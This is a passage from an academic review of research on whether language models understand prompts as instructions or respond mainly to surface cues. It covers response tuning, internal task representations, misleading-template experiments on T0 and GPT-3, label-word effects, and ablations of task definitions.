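Since 2021, instruction tuning has become a standard step in building language models, and much of the research has moved from benchmark datasets to the open-ended requests people type into chatbots. This research has also produced a result that changes what the third premise can mean. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on 1,030 good responses with the requests deleted. Ordinary instruction tuning raises the probability of a response given its instruction. Their method, response tuning, raises the probability of the response after an empty request, so it cannot teach the model which response goes with which instruction.

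They then compared the models on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers to a user request is better. Against an instruction-tuned version of the same model, response-tuned Llama-2 won 43.3% of the time and the untuned model won 2.4%. For OLMo the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality, so if win rates are treated as a linear scale, response tuning kept about 86% of the gain from instruction tuning in both models.

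Hewitt and colleagues explain this by supposing that the pretrained model can already match responses to instructions but gives all proper responses too little probability to produce them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks an untuned model for a tiramisu recipe, and it gives a weight of 1,000 to a further request (such as one for a cake recipe), 10 to a tiramisu recipe and 1 to directions for changing a tyre. The model will write another request. If tuning multiplies the weight of everything that looks like an answer by 1,000, the tiramisu recipe rises to 10,000 and becomes the most likely output, even though no training example paired a recipe with a request for one.

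To test this, they measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct response to an instruction than to the response to a random other instruction. Llama-2 did so for 80.4% of pairs before instruction tuning and 77.4% after, and OLMo for 74.5% before and 74.3% after. This fits the explanation, but the test is fairly easy, because a random response is usually about a different subject and a model could reject it on topic alone. A summary and a translation of the same text would be harder to tell apart.

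Other results in the same paper suggest that a model can appear to follow instructions after very little relevant training. Llama-2 won 22.9% of comparisons when trained only on poems and 23.7% when trained only on school mathematics problems. Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three rules by hand that adjust the untuned model's word probabilities. The rules make the model more likely to stop as the answer gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words. None of them refers to the instruction, yet the adjusted model won 24.4%. One interpretation is that pretraining had already taught the model to follow instructions, and only faults such as rambling got in the way. Another is that the judge rewards answers for being short and well formed. Both are probably partly true. Because the pretraining data might contain instruction-tuning examples, Hewitt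 and colleagues also included OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with four newer models, three sets of responses and human raters. On average across the three sets, raters accepted 84% of the answers from a response-tuned model with 2 billion parameters and 90% from one with 9 billion. Training on instructions still helped. On InFoBench, which splits each request into separate requirements, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them and the response-tuned version met 69%. Asked for exam questions on thermodynamics with keywords in brackets after each question, the response-tuned model understood the request but put the keywords in front.

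Response tuning and the FLAN experiment both remove the instructions, but only the FLAN experiment found serious damage to performance. This is probably because Wei and colleagues kept the inputs. Their model learned to translate a bare English sentence into French and to do something different with other bare inputs, which gave it a competing habit of guessing the task from the data. Response tuning removes the inputs too, so the model can't learn that habit. The measures also differ, since a judge who compares chat answers is more forgiving than a benchmark with one correct label. This explanation remains a guess because nobody has run both methods on the same tasks.

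If Hewitt and colleagues are right, models would still read prompts as instructions, but they would learn to connect instructions with responses in pretraining, and multitask training would mostly bring this ability out. The loss in the FLAN experiment would then not show that instructions in the training data teach a model what instructions mean.

### Task representations inside the model

Researchers can also look for the instruction's effect inside the model. If a model reads "give the antonym" as an instruction, its internal state should represent that task before it receives the input word.

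Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for such a state in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some of their tasks come in pairs that share the same inputs, so topic cannot distinguish them. For example, one task asks for an adjective's antonym and the other for its comparative form. They ran the model on a full prompt, saved its internal state at the last token of the instruction, and copied that state into a second run that contained the query but no instruction. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next words, so the saved state carried usable information about the task. Copying the states from two layers at once helped more than the sum of the effects of copying each one separately.

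Bigoulaeva and colleagues also wrote 200 rewordings of each instruction, and a linear classifier identified the task from the model's internal state more than 98% of the time. This worked in the pretrained models too. They conclude that pretraining is enough to form the task representation, but that instruction tuning is needed before the representation can select which later parts of the network process the query. This agrees well with Hewitt and colleagues' account. But the evidence about selection comes only from the 1-billion-parameter models, and the classifier might be picking up words such as "antonym" that recur across the rewordings.

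Whether this representation matches the one that examples create has had two different answers. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, worked with attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on prompts it answered correctly and averaged each head's output. They then inserted each average into runs with uninformative prompts and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The 20 most effective heads, set A, give a "function vector" for the task:

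v = Σ āₕ, summed over the heads h in A, where āₕ is the average output of head h.

The uninformative prompts were strings of tokens about as probable as the real instruction, passages of unrelated text, and instructions for other tasks. The vector therefore measures what a real instruction adds over irrelevant or misleading wording. Adding it to a run with no instruction raised accuracy over about 50 simple tasks from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

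The same procedure works with examples in place of instructions, but it mostly finds different heads. The two sets of top 20 heads shared only four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models and seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Vectors from instructions also worked better in instruction-tuned models than in pretrained ones, while vectors from examples worked in both.

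Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap between how models process instructions and examples. They translated each attention head's output into the vocabulary words closest to it and looked for heads whose words describe the task. For antonyms, these heads give words like "opposite" and "reverse". Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. One head in Llama-3.1-8B gives "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list that pairs England with London and Korea with Seoul. Copying a word from the prompt could explain the first case but not the second, because the list never mentions cities.

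These results are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues chose them by the words they encode. Yang and colleagues also used a loose criterion, under which a head qualifies if one of its ten closest words is on a list of task words for at least 10% of the prompts. When they copied the average output of these heads into prompts with no task description, they recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the performance depends on other parts of the model.

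Yang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why a model can understand a task and still fail when the wording changes. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the task heads more strongly, and amplifying those heads corrected some of the failures. On this account, a poorly worded prompt signals the right task only weakly. A model could then be sensitive to wording and still read prompts as instructions, though unreliably.

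All three studies use simple tasks, and none examines T0 or FLAN. Davidson and colleagues left out some classification datasets because a model must know the answer format to predict the right token, and short instructions may not convey that format. The argument about surface format depends mostly on such tasks.

### Which part of the prompt produces the gain

The main objection to the instruction-reading view is that a performance gain does not show which part of the prompt produced it. Comparing T0 with T5+LM measures the benefit of training but does not isolate the effect of the prompts' wording. T0 may have learned what questions mean, or only how to choose from a list of options and respond to familiar layouts. The FLAN experiment does change the prompts, but removing a template removes both its layout and its meaning, much as Lin and colleagues' raw-field queries did.

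An experiment in the FLAN paper strengthens the objection. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN and LaMDA-PT soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input that don't correspond to words. They trained each prompt on 32 labelled examples of a task from a group that FLAN had not seen. FLAN averaged 78.1 over eight datasets and LaMDA-PT averaged 63.8, and on RTE they scored 83.0 and 52.4. Some of what multitask training teaches is therefore useful without any written instruction. An and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kung and Peng, whose models generalized about as well after training with misleading task definitions.

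Defenders of the view can reasonably argue that a model using only layout could not choose between French and German. They can add that dataset names, which identify the task about as well as a sentence does, kept only half of FLAN's gain. FLAN also reversed its answer correctly when Wei and colleagues flipped a question about the sentiment of a text. But the same paper reports that when FLAN was asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. It had picked up the word "Danish" but missed what the sentence asked for. Together, these results show that FLAN uses some of the words in its prompts, but not that it reads the prompts as instructions.

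A stronger defence of this view would need sensitivity tests such as Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates, which change the prompt's meaning while keeping the model the same.

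## The view that prompts work mainly as surface cues

Webson and Pavlick ran those tests, and their results are the main evidence for the opposite view. On this view, what a template asks matters much less than its format. The template helps because it puts the data into a shape the model can handle, with two texts in familiar places, a question mark, and an answer of "yes" or "no".

### Five kinds of template

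Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds. The last column below shows how a person who takes each template literally would answer for the earlier pair, "A dog is asleep on the porch" and "An animal is on the porch". The correct NLI answer for this pair is "yes".

| Kind | Number | Example | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? | Yes |
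| Moderately misleading | 5 | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? | No |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | {premise} Is this a sports news? {hypothesis} | No |
| Irrelevant | 5 | {premise} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{hypothesis}"? | No clear question |
| Null | 6 | {premise} {hypothesis} | No question |

They also chose 13 pairs of target words, giving over 390 combinations of template and target words. When comparing templates, they always used "yes" and "no", the pair that worked best. They fixed the wording before the main evaluation so that they could not adjust it to suit the results.

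The smallest model was ALBERT, a fill-in-the-blank model with 235 million parameters, and the largest was GPT-3, with 175 billion. Three sizes of T5+LM, two sizes of T0, and T0++ were in between. T0++ was trained on 55 datasets instead of T0's 39. Neither set included NLI, so NLI was an unseen task for every version of T0.

Most of the results are for RTE, whose validation set has 277 pairs. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned each of the smaller models on 4 to 256 labelled examples. They repeated this with four random seeds, each selecting a different block of examples that was the same for every model. They tested the 11-billion-parameter models with only 0 and 16 examples because more settings would have been too expensive. GPT-3 was given 16 examples in the prompt, the most that would fit, and was run only once per template.

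### Learning from a few examples

This table gives the median accuracy on RTE after 16 examples, in percent. A model that always answered "yes" would score 52.7.

| Model | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (235M) | 67.0 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 63.9 | 57.2 |
| T5+LM (3B) | 58.7 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| T5+LM (11B) | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
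| T0 (3B) | 72.4 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| T0 (11B) | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| T0++ (11B) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

For ALBERT and all the T0 models, templates containing an irrelevant remark about zoning or Japanese stock worked about as well as templates that asked a sensible question. For the smaller T0, the medians for the two kinds of template were within three points of each other at every training size from 4 to 128 examples. The two kinds also performed similarly on ANLI, a harder NLI collection. With 1,024 examples, ALBERT's median was 55.6% for both.

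Null templates did far worse, usually by 8 to 11 points. So adding text around the data helps a lot, even if the text is irrelevant. Lin and colleagues' random-word queries resemble irrelevant templates, and their raw-field queries resemble null templates, but they used these queries only to search for training examples.

Misleading templates had no consistent effect. ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM did better with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones, while both sizes of T0 did better with the moderately misleading ones. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one kind of misleading template. However, their summary of the tests shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5+LM.

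A punctuation experiment makes the similar scores from irrelevant and instructive templates harder to interpret. Both kinds of template put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks from the irrelevant templates, the scores of ALBERT and the smaller T0 fell substantially. Removing them from the instructive templates did not significantly change either model's scores.

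This is good evidence for surface cues, because two punctuation marks produced much of the effect that people attribute to instructions. It also implies that the words of a sensible question have some effect, since they made up for the missing punctuation and the irrelevant words did not. Instructive and irrelevant templates may therefore have performed similarly partly because each contained a sufficient cue. For T5+LM, by contrast, removing punctuation improved performance with instructive templates and had no effect with irrelevant ones.

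### With no examples at all

With zero shots, only the T0 models scored well enough to be informative. The table gives the average accuracy for each kind of template, calculated from the individual scores in Webson and Pavlick's appendix.

| Templates | T0 (3B) | T0 (11B) | T0++ (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
| Extremely misleading | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
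| Irrelevant | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |

The smallest model hardly distinguished a proper question from one about sports news. The gap between instructive and extremely misleading templates was 0.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter T0, 14.3 for the larger T0 and 18.9 for T0++. In Webson and Pavlick's tests, T0++ was the only model with significantly higher scores on instructive templates than on every other kind. (The appendix lists the same two null scores for T0++ as for the smallest T0, probably by mistake, so the null comparison is doubtful.)

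Webson and Pavlick still consider T0++ too successful with bad prompts. It scored 78% on NLI with a template that asked whether the text was grammatically correct. Experts wrote the RTE sentences, all of which are grammatical, so a model that answered the question would always say "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ must have been judging something about the relation between the two sentences. Webson and Pavlick point out that it scored no better with "Are we justified in saying" (77%), but that was the weakest of the ten instructive templates, and the average was five points higher.

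T0++ responded very differently to other extremely misleading templates. When the template asked "Is this French?", it scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% a model would score by truthfully answering "no" every time. With the sports question it scored 53.1%. Since both scores are near 50%, T0++ may have answered these two questions as asked or answered more or less at random, but either way it did not keep judging entailment as it did with the grammar question. With the five irrelevant templates, it scored between 48% and 51% on three, and 67% and 72% on the other two. The 72% came from a remark about Middle English inflections. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing so well with that template, but Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) later found that people do, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*

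### How equal the scores really are

A difference that fails a significance test may still be real. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge this and rest their argument on how small the differences are. Their appendix gives the averages and spreads for each kind of template, so readers can check the size of the differences.

After 32 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 averaged 76.3% with instructive templates and 76.2% with irrelevant ones. If each run counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2.1 to 2.2 points, so the instruction is unlikely to have helped much in this case.

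For the 11-billion-parameter T5+LM after 16 examples, the averages were 68.0% and 63.7%, and the interval for the difference is about 0.9 to 7.7 points. The difference was not significant in Webson and Pavlick's test, which sets a stricter threshold because they make many comparisons, but it is probably not zero. GPT-3's interval runs from about −2 to 6.5 points, which is too wide to show either equality or a useful advantage. If anything, these intervals are too narrow, because the runs share templates and training examples. After 128 examples, the smaller T5+LM also had a higher median with instructive templates (80.0%) than with irrelevant ones (74.7%).

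So the claim of equality is well supported for T0 and less so for models without instruction tuning. One would expect the opposite if T0's training had taught it to depend on instructions. Webson and Pavlick notice the same pattern and call T0 "somewhat too robust". A model trained on hundreds of prompts may recognise a pair of sentences and a yes/no answer so readily that the question in between has little effect.

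Webson and Pavlick's procedure could also have hidden some differences. For each run, they kept the model from the training epoch with the highest validation accuracy, then reported accuracy on the same validation set. This inflates every score, probably more so where accuracy fluctuates most from epoch to epoch. In their earlier abstract, they wrote that models "learn just as fast" with many bad prompts. In the July 2022 conference version, they changed this to "can learn just as fast", which fits the data better.

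### Target words

The choice of answer words mattered much more than the wording of the question. Webson and Pavlick used 13 pairs of target words: "yes" and "no", six pairs with similar meanings (such as "true" and "false"), three arbitrary pairs (such as "cat" and "dog"), and three reversed pairs (such as "no" for entailment and "yes" for its absence).

When ALBERT was trained on 32 examples with its best instructive template, "Are we justified in saying that", its median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes" and "no" as target words than with the same words reversed. Changing the kind of template had a much smaller effect. At the same training size, ALBERT scored 9.7 points higher with its best kind of template (irrelevant) than with its worst (null).

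This partly supports the idea that models understand their prompts. If "yes" and "no" were arbitrary symbols to the model, it would learn either assignment equally fast. It learned the reversed pair more slowly, so it must use some of the words' ordinary meaning. A person would also struggle to answer "no" whenever the answer was yes.

The target words had more effect than the template. The smaller T0 often learned much faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as the target words than from a proper NLI question with "cat" and "dog". If "yes" helped because it correctly answered the template's question, it should have lost its advantage when the question was about the word "the". T0 seems instead to associate "yes" with pairs of sentences that agree, whatever the template asks.

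The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because nothing in the prompt explains that "cat" means entailment. Webson and Pavlick reply that people can learn an arbitrary code quickly, citing an experiment in which adults reached 60% accuracy within 18 trials without any verbal instructions. With many of the arbitrary pairs, the model struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples. However, the adults only had to say which of two quantities was larger, which is easier than NLI.

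The models also learned more slowly when "yes" and "no" were replaced with words that mean nearly the same thing. With "agree" and "disagree" or "good" and "bad", they did not catch up until they had seen 256 examples. "Good" is an odd reply to "Are we justified in saying that?", so a careful reader might hesitate too, but a person would not need hundreds of examples to get used to it.

A fairer test tells the model which word to output for each class. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) did this on nine two-class datasets without giving examples. It used natural pairs ("positive" and "negative"), neutral pairs ("foo" and "bar") and flipped pairs ("negative" for a positive review). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer did worse with neutral words than with natural ones, but the gap nearly disappeared for ChatGPT and GPT-4.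 Large models can therefore follow arbitrary labels that smaller ones have trouble with, provided the prompt defines them.

Flipped words were much harder. Flan-T5, a family of T5 models trained by FLAN's method, averaged significantly below 50%, so it tended to choose the word that usually fits the class instead of following the stated rule. Even the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 only matched random guessing when the prompt swapped a dataset's own label names, though they beat it when they could write out their reasoning first.

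The usual meanings of label words also affect a model's answers when examples, rather than instructions, define the labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 eight movie reviews with their sentiment labels swapped. Its accuracy against the true labels fell from 92.5% with correct examples to 47.4%, whereas a model that fully adopted the swapped labels would have fallen below 10%. The prompt still asked the model to classify the review's sentiment, so part of its resistance to the swap may come from following that instruction.

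### Prompts borrowed from other tasks

Webson and Pavlick wrote bad templates on purpose, whereas Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, used good templates on the wrong tasks. He collected prompts from 20 tasks and standardised their slots so that each prompt could take data from any of eight datasets. In one of his illustrations, he puts the problem "What is 2+2?" into a template for comparing word senses. The problem becomes sentence A, the possible answers become sentence B, and the question is whether "math problem" has a similar meaning in both.

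He tested the 3-billion-parameter T0 without any examples. A dataset's own prompts performed best on only one of the eight datasets. On RTE, the median accuracy was 61.4% with RTE's own prompts and 73.3% with prompts from MathQA, a collection of mathematics problems. Accuracy on the raw data without a prompt was 59.6%, so RTE's own prompts improved it by less than two points and MathQA's by almost 14.

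RTE is the only one of the eight datasets where the ranking of prompts is clearly informative. Most scores were close to chance on the three ANLI sets (33%, with three possible answers) and on the word-sense dataset (50%, with two). The best score on CB, which also has three possible answers, was 34%. With scores this close to chance, the result that own prompts won on only one of the eight datasets could easily be due to noise.

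Orlanski ranked all 95 prompts on each dataset, with 1 as the best. Prompts that listed the answer choices had a median rank of 33, compared with 52 for those that didn't. When the choices were set out as distinct options, such as "A) yes B) no C) maybe", the median improved to 22. MathQA's prompts have this layout, which may be why they worked on RTE. Layout can't be the whole explanation, though, because another set of multiple-choice prompts, written for judging negotiations on Craigslist, scored only 49.8% on RTE.

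Borrowed prompts also give the model some correct information about the new task. They list the correct answer choices, and Orlanski often added a few words such as "what is the sentiment" to fill an empty slot. He also used only the smallest T0, whose scores barely differed between good and misleading templates in Webson and Pavlick's zero-shot tests. The result might well differ with T0++.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, found another case in which mismatched words did little harm. They gave models four example translations in two groups, each under a heading that described how they had picked the examples, such as "examples with similar words". The headings usually improved translation, and in most cases they still did with random nouns, as in "examples with similar nobody". But the instruction to translate stayed in the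 prompt, and a translator does not need to know how someone chose the examples. The experiment therefore shows that models can disregard an unnecessary description, which people can do too.

### From success with bad prompts to doubts about understanding

Webson and Pavlick argue that models probably do not use instructions as people do. A person who understands instructions does better with a good one than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one or none, but most models do about as well with some bad prompts as with good ones. They say that others had applied the same reasoning to word order. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) found that NLI models mostly gave the same answer when the words of a sentence were in random order, which people find very difficult to read. In both cases, models succeed under conditions where people fail, which suggests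 that they do the task differently.

The argument depends on how people behave, which Webson and Pavlick initially assumed instead of measuring. It also depends on whether something other than a failure to understand could explain the equal scores, and they consider several such explanations.

Equal scores across prompts may only mean that the task is too hard for the model. Webson and Pavlick tested T0 on pronouns with sensible questions such as 'Does "{pronoun}" refer to {referent}?' and absurd ones such as 'Did "{pronoun}" eat cakes with {referent}?' The sensible questions averaged 62.1% and the absurd ones 62.0%. Five of the eight absurd questions gave exactly 63.5%, the score for answering "no" to all 104 items. T0 could barely do the task with any wording, so the similar averages don't show that it ignores the meaning of prompts. Lack of competence is less of a problem on RTE, where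 T0 reaches about 83% after 128 examples.

A deeper version of this objection is that no model reasons about entailment at all. If models rely on shortcuts, such as treating sentences that share many words as entailments, a correct description of the task can't help them. Webson and Pavlick answer with what they call preliminary results, in which ALBERT, after a few RTE examples, did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset where such shortcuts give wrong answers. They also found that misleading templates did worst on cases where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it, so the template may have some influence on which shortcuts a model picks up.

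Models might understand a template but not comply with it. Webson and Pavlick reply that performance would then be the same across kinds of template, whereas null templates, for example, consistently perform worse. This result rules out a model that ignores the template entirely. It doesn't rule out a model that ignores the template's meaning but responds to its punctuation, which is the surface-cue view, or one that understands a template's question about French but judges entailment anyway.

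The few-shot experiments are a poor test of whether a model follows instructions because they reward ignoring the instruction. Every labelled example under the sports-news template carries the answer to the entailment question, so a model that followed the template would get many of its training examples wrong, and each update would push it away from the instruction. A sensible person would also give up on the sports question after a few such corrections. The zero-shot scores are more informative here, and T0++ was also most sensitive to meaning in that setting.

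A related objection is that the data contains spurious cues that are easier to use than the instruction. Webson and Pavlick answer that, under a given seed, all templates came with the same training examples and therefore the same cues, so the cues alone cannot explain why some templates beat others. This is right about the differences between templates but doesn't explain the similarities. If easy cues are enough to reach 80%, instructive and irrelevant templates could both get there without showing whether the model understood either. Webson and Pavlick suggest that features of the prompt and the data interact, with the effect of punctuation as a possible example, but leave the details open.

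Later experiments separate competence from compliance by asking a model to do something different with a task it can already do. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models ordinary questions and then the same questions with an unusual instruction: choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. Their failure rate counts only the items a model had already got right:

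failure rate = P(usual answer under the unusual instruction | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

When told to pick a wrong option on school reading-comprehension questions, the model with 0.8 billion parameters nearly always picked the correct one, a failure rate of 95.7%. The 27-billion-parameter model's failure rate was 4.2%. The smallest models clearly could answer the questions but didn't follow the instruction, although the experiment can't show whether they understood it and disregarded it or didn't understand it.

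Wording had a large influence in between. On sentiment in financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings of the same request. Because the rate can only range from 0% to 100%, a spread that large means the model mostly obeyed some phrasings and mostly ignored others. Greater size did not completely remove the problem. On one arithmetic dataset, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter one (18% against 5%).

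*Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) found a similar effect of size using random words. Adding instructions to a prompt with examples improved the classification scores of GPT2-xl, a small early model, by 12.5% on average, whether the instructions were relevant or random. Llama-2-70B gained 18.5% from relevant instructions and only 0.1% from random ones. Size alone is not enough, because GPT-3 is larger than Llama-2-70B and hardly distinguished Webson and Pavlick's templates. The smaller T0 hardly distinguished them either, despite its instruction tuning. The models that depend most on the prompt's meaning tend to be both large and instruction-tuned, which would explain why T0++ and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen behave so differently from the models behind the original argument.

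Much stronger models still have trouble with unusual instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested leading models of that year on requests that go against habits learned in training, such as writing code without comments or giving deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall on the English questions, at 75.7%, and models that reason at length before answering generally did better than the others. These models can usually describe such requests accurately, so their failures look more like habit than misunderstanding.

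## The view that models read only part of a prompt

A model may use some parts of a prompt and neglect others. On this middle view, it takes the permitted answers and the expected form of the output from the instruction and makes some use of the remaining words, with larger models using them more. This would explain why the smallest T0 did nearly as well with a question about sports news as with a sensible one, while T0++ did much worse with the sports question. If so, deleting some sentences from an instruction should greatly reduce performance, while deleting others should barely affect it, and the sentences that matter most should be those about the output.

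T0's templates are too short for a good test, since many are a single question. Super-NaturalInstructions, a later collection, is better suited because each task has worked examples and a written definition, often several sentences long. In one task, the model is given two sentences about religions and must decide whether the second is a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or unrelated. The task's definition describes a stereotype as "a widely held but oversimplified notion of a group of people". In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) used the collection's 757 English training tasks to test which parts of such definitions matter.

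### Removing one kind of content at a time

Three of the researchers sorted the text of every definition into eight types: the main description of the input, further details of the input, the action to perform, mentions of the input within the action, the main description of the output, further details of the output, the list of labels, and the label definitions. In the example above, the explanation of "stereotype" is a label definition. When all three sorted the same 150 definitions, they agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

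They then deleted one type of content, or a group of types, from every definition and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on what was left. They tested each copy on 76 tasks held out from the 757, with the same content deleted from the test definitions. Every prompt contained two worked examples, even when it had no definition, so the experiment measures what a definition adds to two examples.

The scores use Rouge-L, which compares the model's output with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and combines the shares of the output and the reference that this sequence covers. Identical texts score 100. For one-word labels, Rouge-L is equivalent to exact matching.

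The table shows results for T5-XL, the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. The share of the gain kept is measured relative to the score without a definition.

| Definition | All tasks | Share of gain kept | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.63 | 100% | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| Replaced by structured metadata | 53.21 | 96% | 73.43 | 39.24 |
| Without further details of input and output | 52.16 | 84% | 66.70 | 40.60 |
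| Without any description of the input | 51.61 | 78% | 64.94 | 41.92 |
| Words shuffled | 48.57 | 46% | 64.10 | 37.26 |
| Without label definitions | 47.25 | 32% | 61.28 | 37.04 |
| Without the label list | 46.34 | 22% | 60.45 | 36.09 |
| None | 44.26 | 0% | 55.64 | 35.99 |
| Without any label information | 43.85 | −4% | 55.30 | 35.53 |

The full definition adds 9.37 points, and shuffling its words keeps 4.31 of them, or about 46%. Lin and colleagues' random-word queries kept a similar 41%, but the similarity means little because a shuffled definition still contains "stereotype", "religions" and every permitted answer, and a person could often guess the task from it. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) compared shuffling with random words directly, by having a model extract answers from written-out reasoning for competition mathematics problems. Random words left accuracy below 3%,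 no better than no reasoning, whereas shuffling the original words preserved most of the benefit. The effects on instructions may differ, but shuffling is clearly the milder treatment.

Shuffling also kept 56% of the gain on classification but only 25% on generation, where the model has to write its own text. A list of labels is still fairly usable when shuffled, but a request such as "create a question that can be answered from the story" depends more on how its words relate to each other.

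The label information made up a fifth of the text, and deleting it removed the entire gain. This is the strongest support for the middle view, because most of the definition was still there. The metadata result also supports this view. Yin and colleagues replaced each definition with a form listing the task's category, type of reasoning, subject area and labels, and the average barely changed. On generation tasks alone, though, the form kept only 63% of the gain. Metadata also carries meaning, since an entry like "fact verification" names the task, much as the dataset names did in the FLAN experiment.

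Yin and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the input aren't necessary, and on average they do seem dispensable. For T5-XL, however, removing them lowered its classification score by 5.9 points and slightly raised its generation score. The two worked examples probably limit the loss, because they already show what an input looks like.

Deleting the label information from the classification tasks lowered T5-XL's generation score by 5.6 points, to just below its score with no definitions at all, even though generation tasks have no labels to list or define. No simple account of partial reading fits this result, and Yin and colleagues do not explain it. Retraining may be the reason. If the training definitions lose their most useful sentences, a model gains less from reading definitions and may learn to rely on the worked examples for every task. If so, the experiment measures both which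 sentences a model needs and which sentences train it to use the others.

The definition helped larger models more, adding 1.5 points for BART-Large, 4.0 for T5-Large (770 million parameters) and 9.4 for T5-XL. Deleting the further details of input and output, 44% of the text, made almost no difference to the two smaller models but lowered T5-XL's score by about 1.5 points. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and BART-Large differs from the others in more than size. BART-Large's scores are still a reason for caution about BART0, which Lin and colleagues built from the same pretrained model. With full definitions, BART-Large scored 48.9 on classification, below the 53.4 achieved by picking a permitted label at random.

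### Labels seen and unseen in training

The label list and the label definitions have different effects. Yin and colleagues split the held-out classification tasks by whether a training task had used the same set of labels, then measured how the score changed when they removed each kind of content.

| Label set | Label list removed | Label definitions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +0.12 | −13.21 |
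| Unseen in training | −15.85 | −6.09 |

A model that has seen "Yes" and "No" as answers in many training tasks doesn't need a list of those options, but it still needs the prompt to indicate what "Yes" means in the current task. In one task of the collection, "Yes" means that a verb in a news text refers to something that does not happen. In another, it means that one event could plausibly make a person want another. The list of options becomes essential when the labels are new, because the model would otherwise have to infer them from two examples.

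The 13-point loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learns only which answers are allowed, because the allowed answers were familiar in those tasks. The removed sentences explained how to choose between those answers, so the model was using meaning, at least in the text that defines each label.

### Definitions cut to less than half their length

Yin and colleagues also used the model's own scores to choose what to delete. They took models trained on full definitions and shortened the definitions only at test time. An algorithm parsed each definition into nested phrases and tried deleting them, from the largest down to single words. It deleted a phrase whenever doing so did not lower the score on 100 examples of the task. The researchers then tested the shortened definition on 100 other examples of the same task.

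The algorithm kept 41% of the tokens in T5-XL's definitions, and the model's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1. For T5-Large it kept 34%, and the score rose by 1.6 points. For BART-Large it kept 52%, and the score rose by 1.2. Most of the shortened definitions were broken sentences. The algorithm kept 80% of the label definitions and 66% of the output descriptions, but only about a third of the main input descriptions. It also removed about half of the text on the action to perform, sometimes including the main verb. In at least one case a few of the labels were enough, and the model apparently inferred the rest.

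This is weaker evidence of partial reading than it looks. The algorithm used 100 labelled examples to search for a text that scores well. Finding one doesn't show that the model ignored the deleted words in the original, and the higher scores suggest that some of those words had been hurting its performance. A person who knows the genre could also do many of these tasks from abbreviated instructions such as "review, 1 star to 5 stars".

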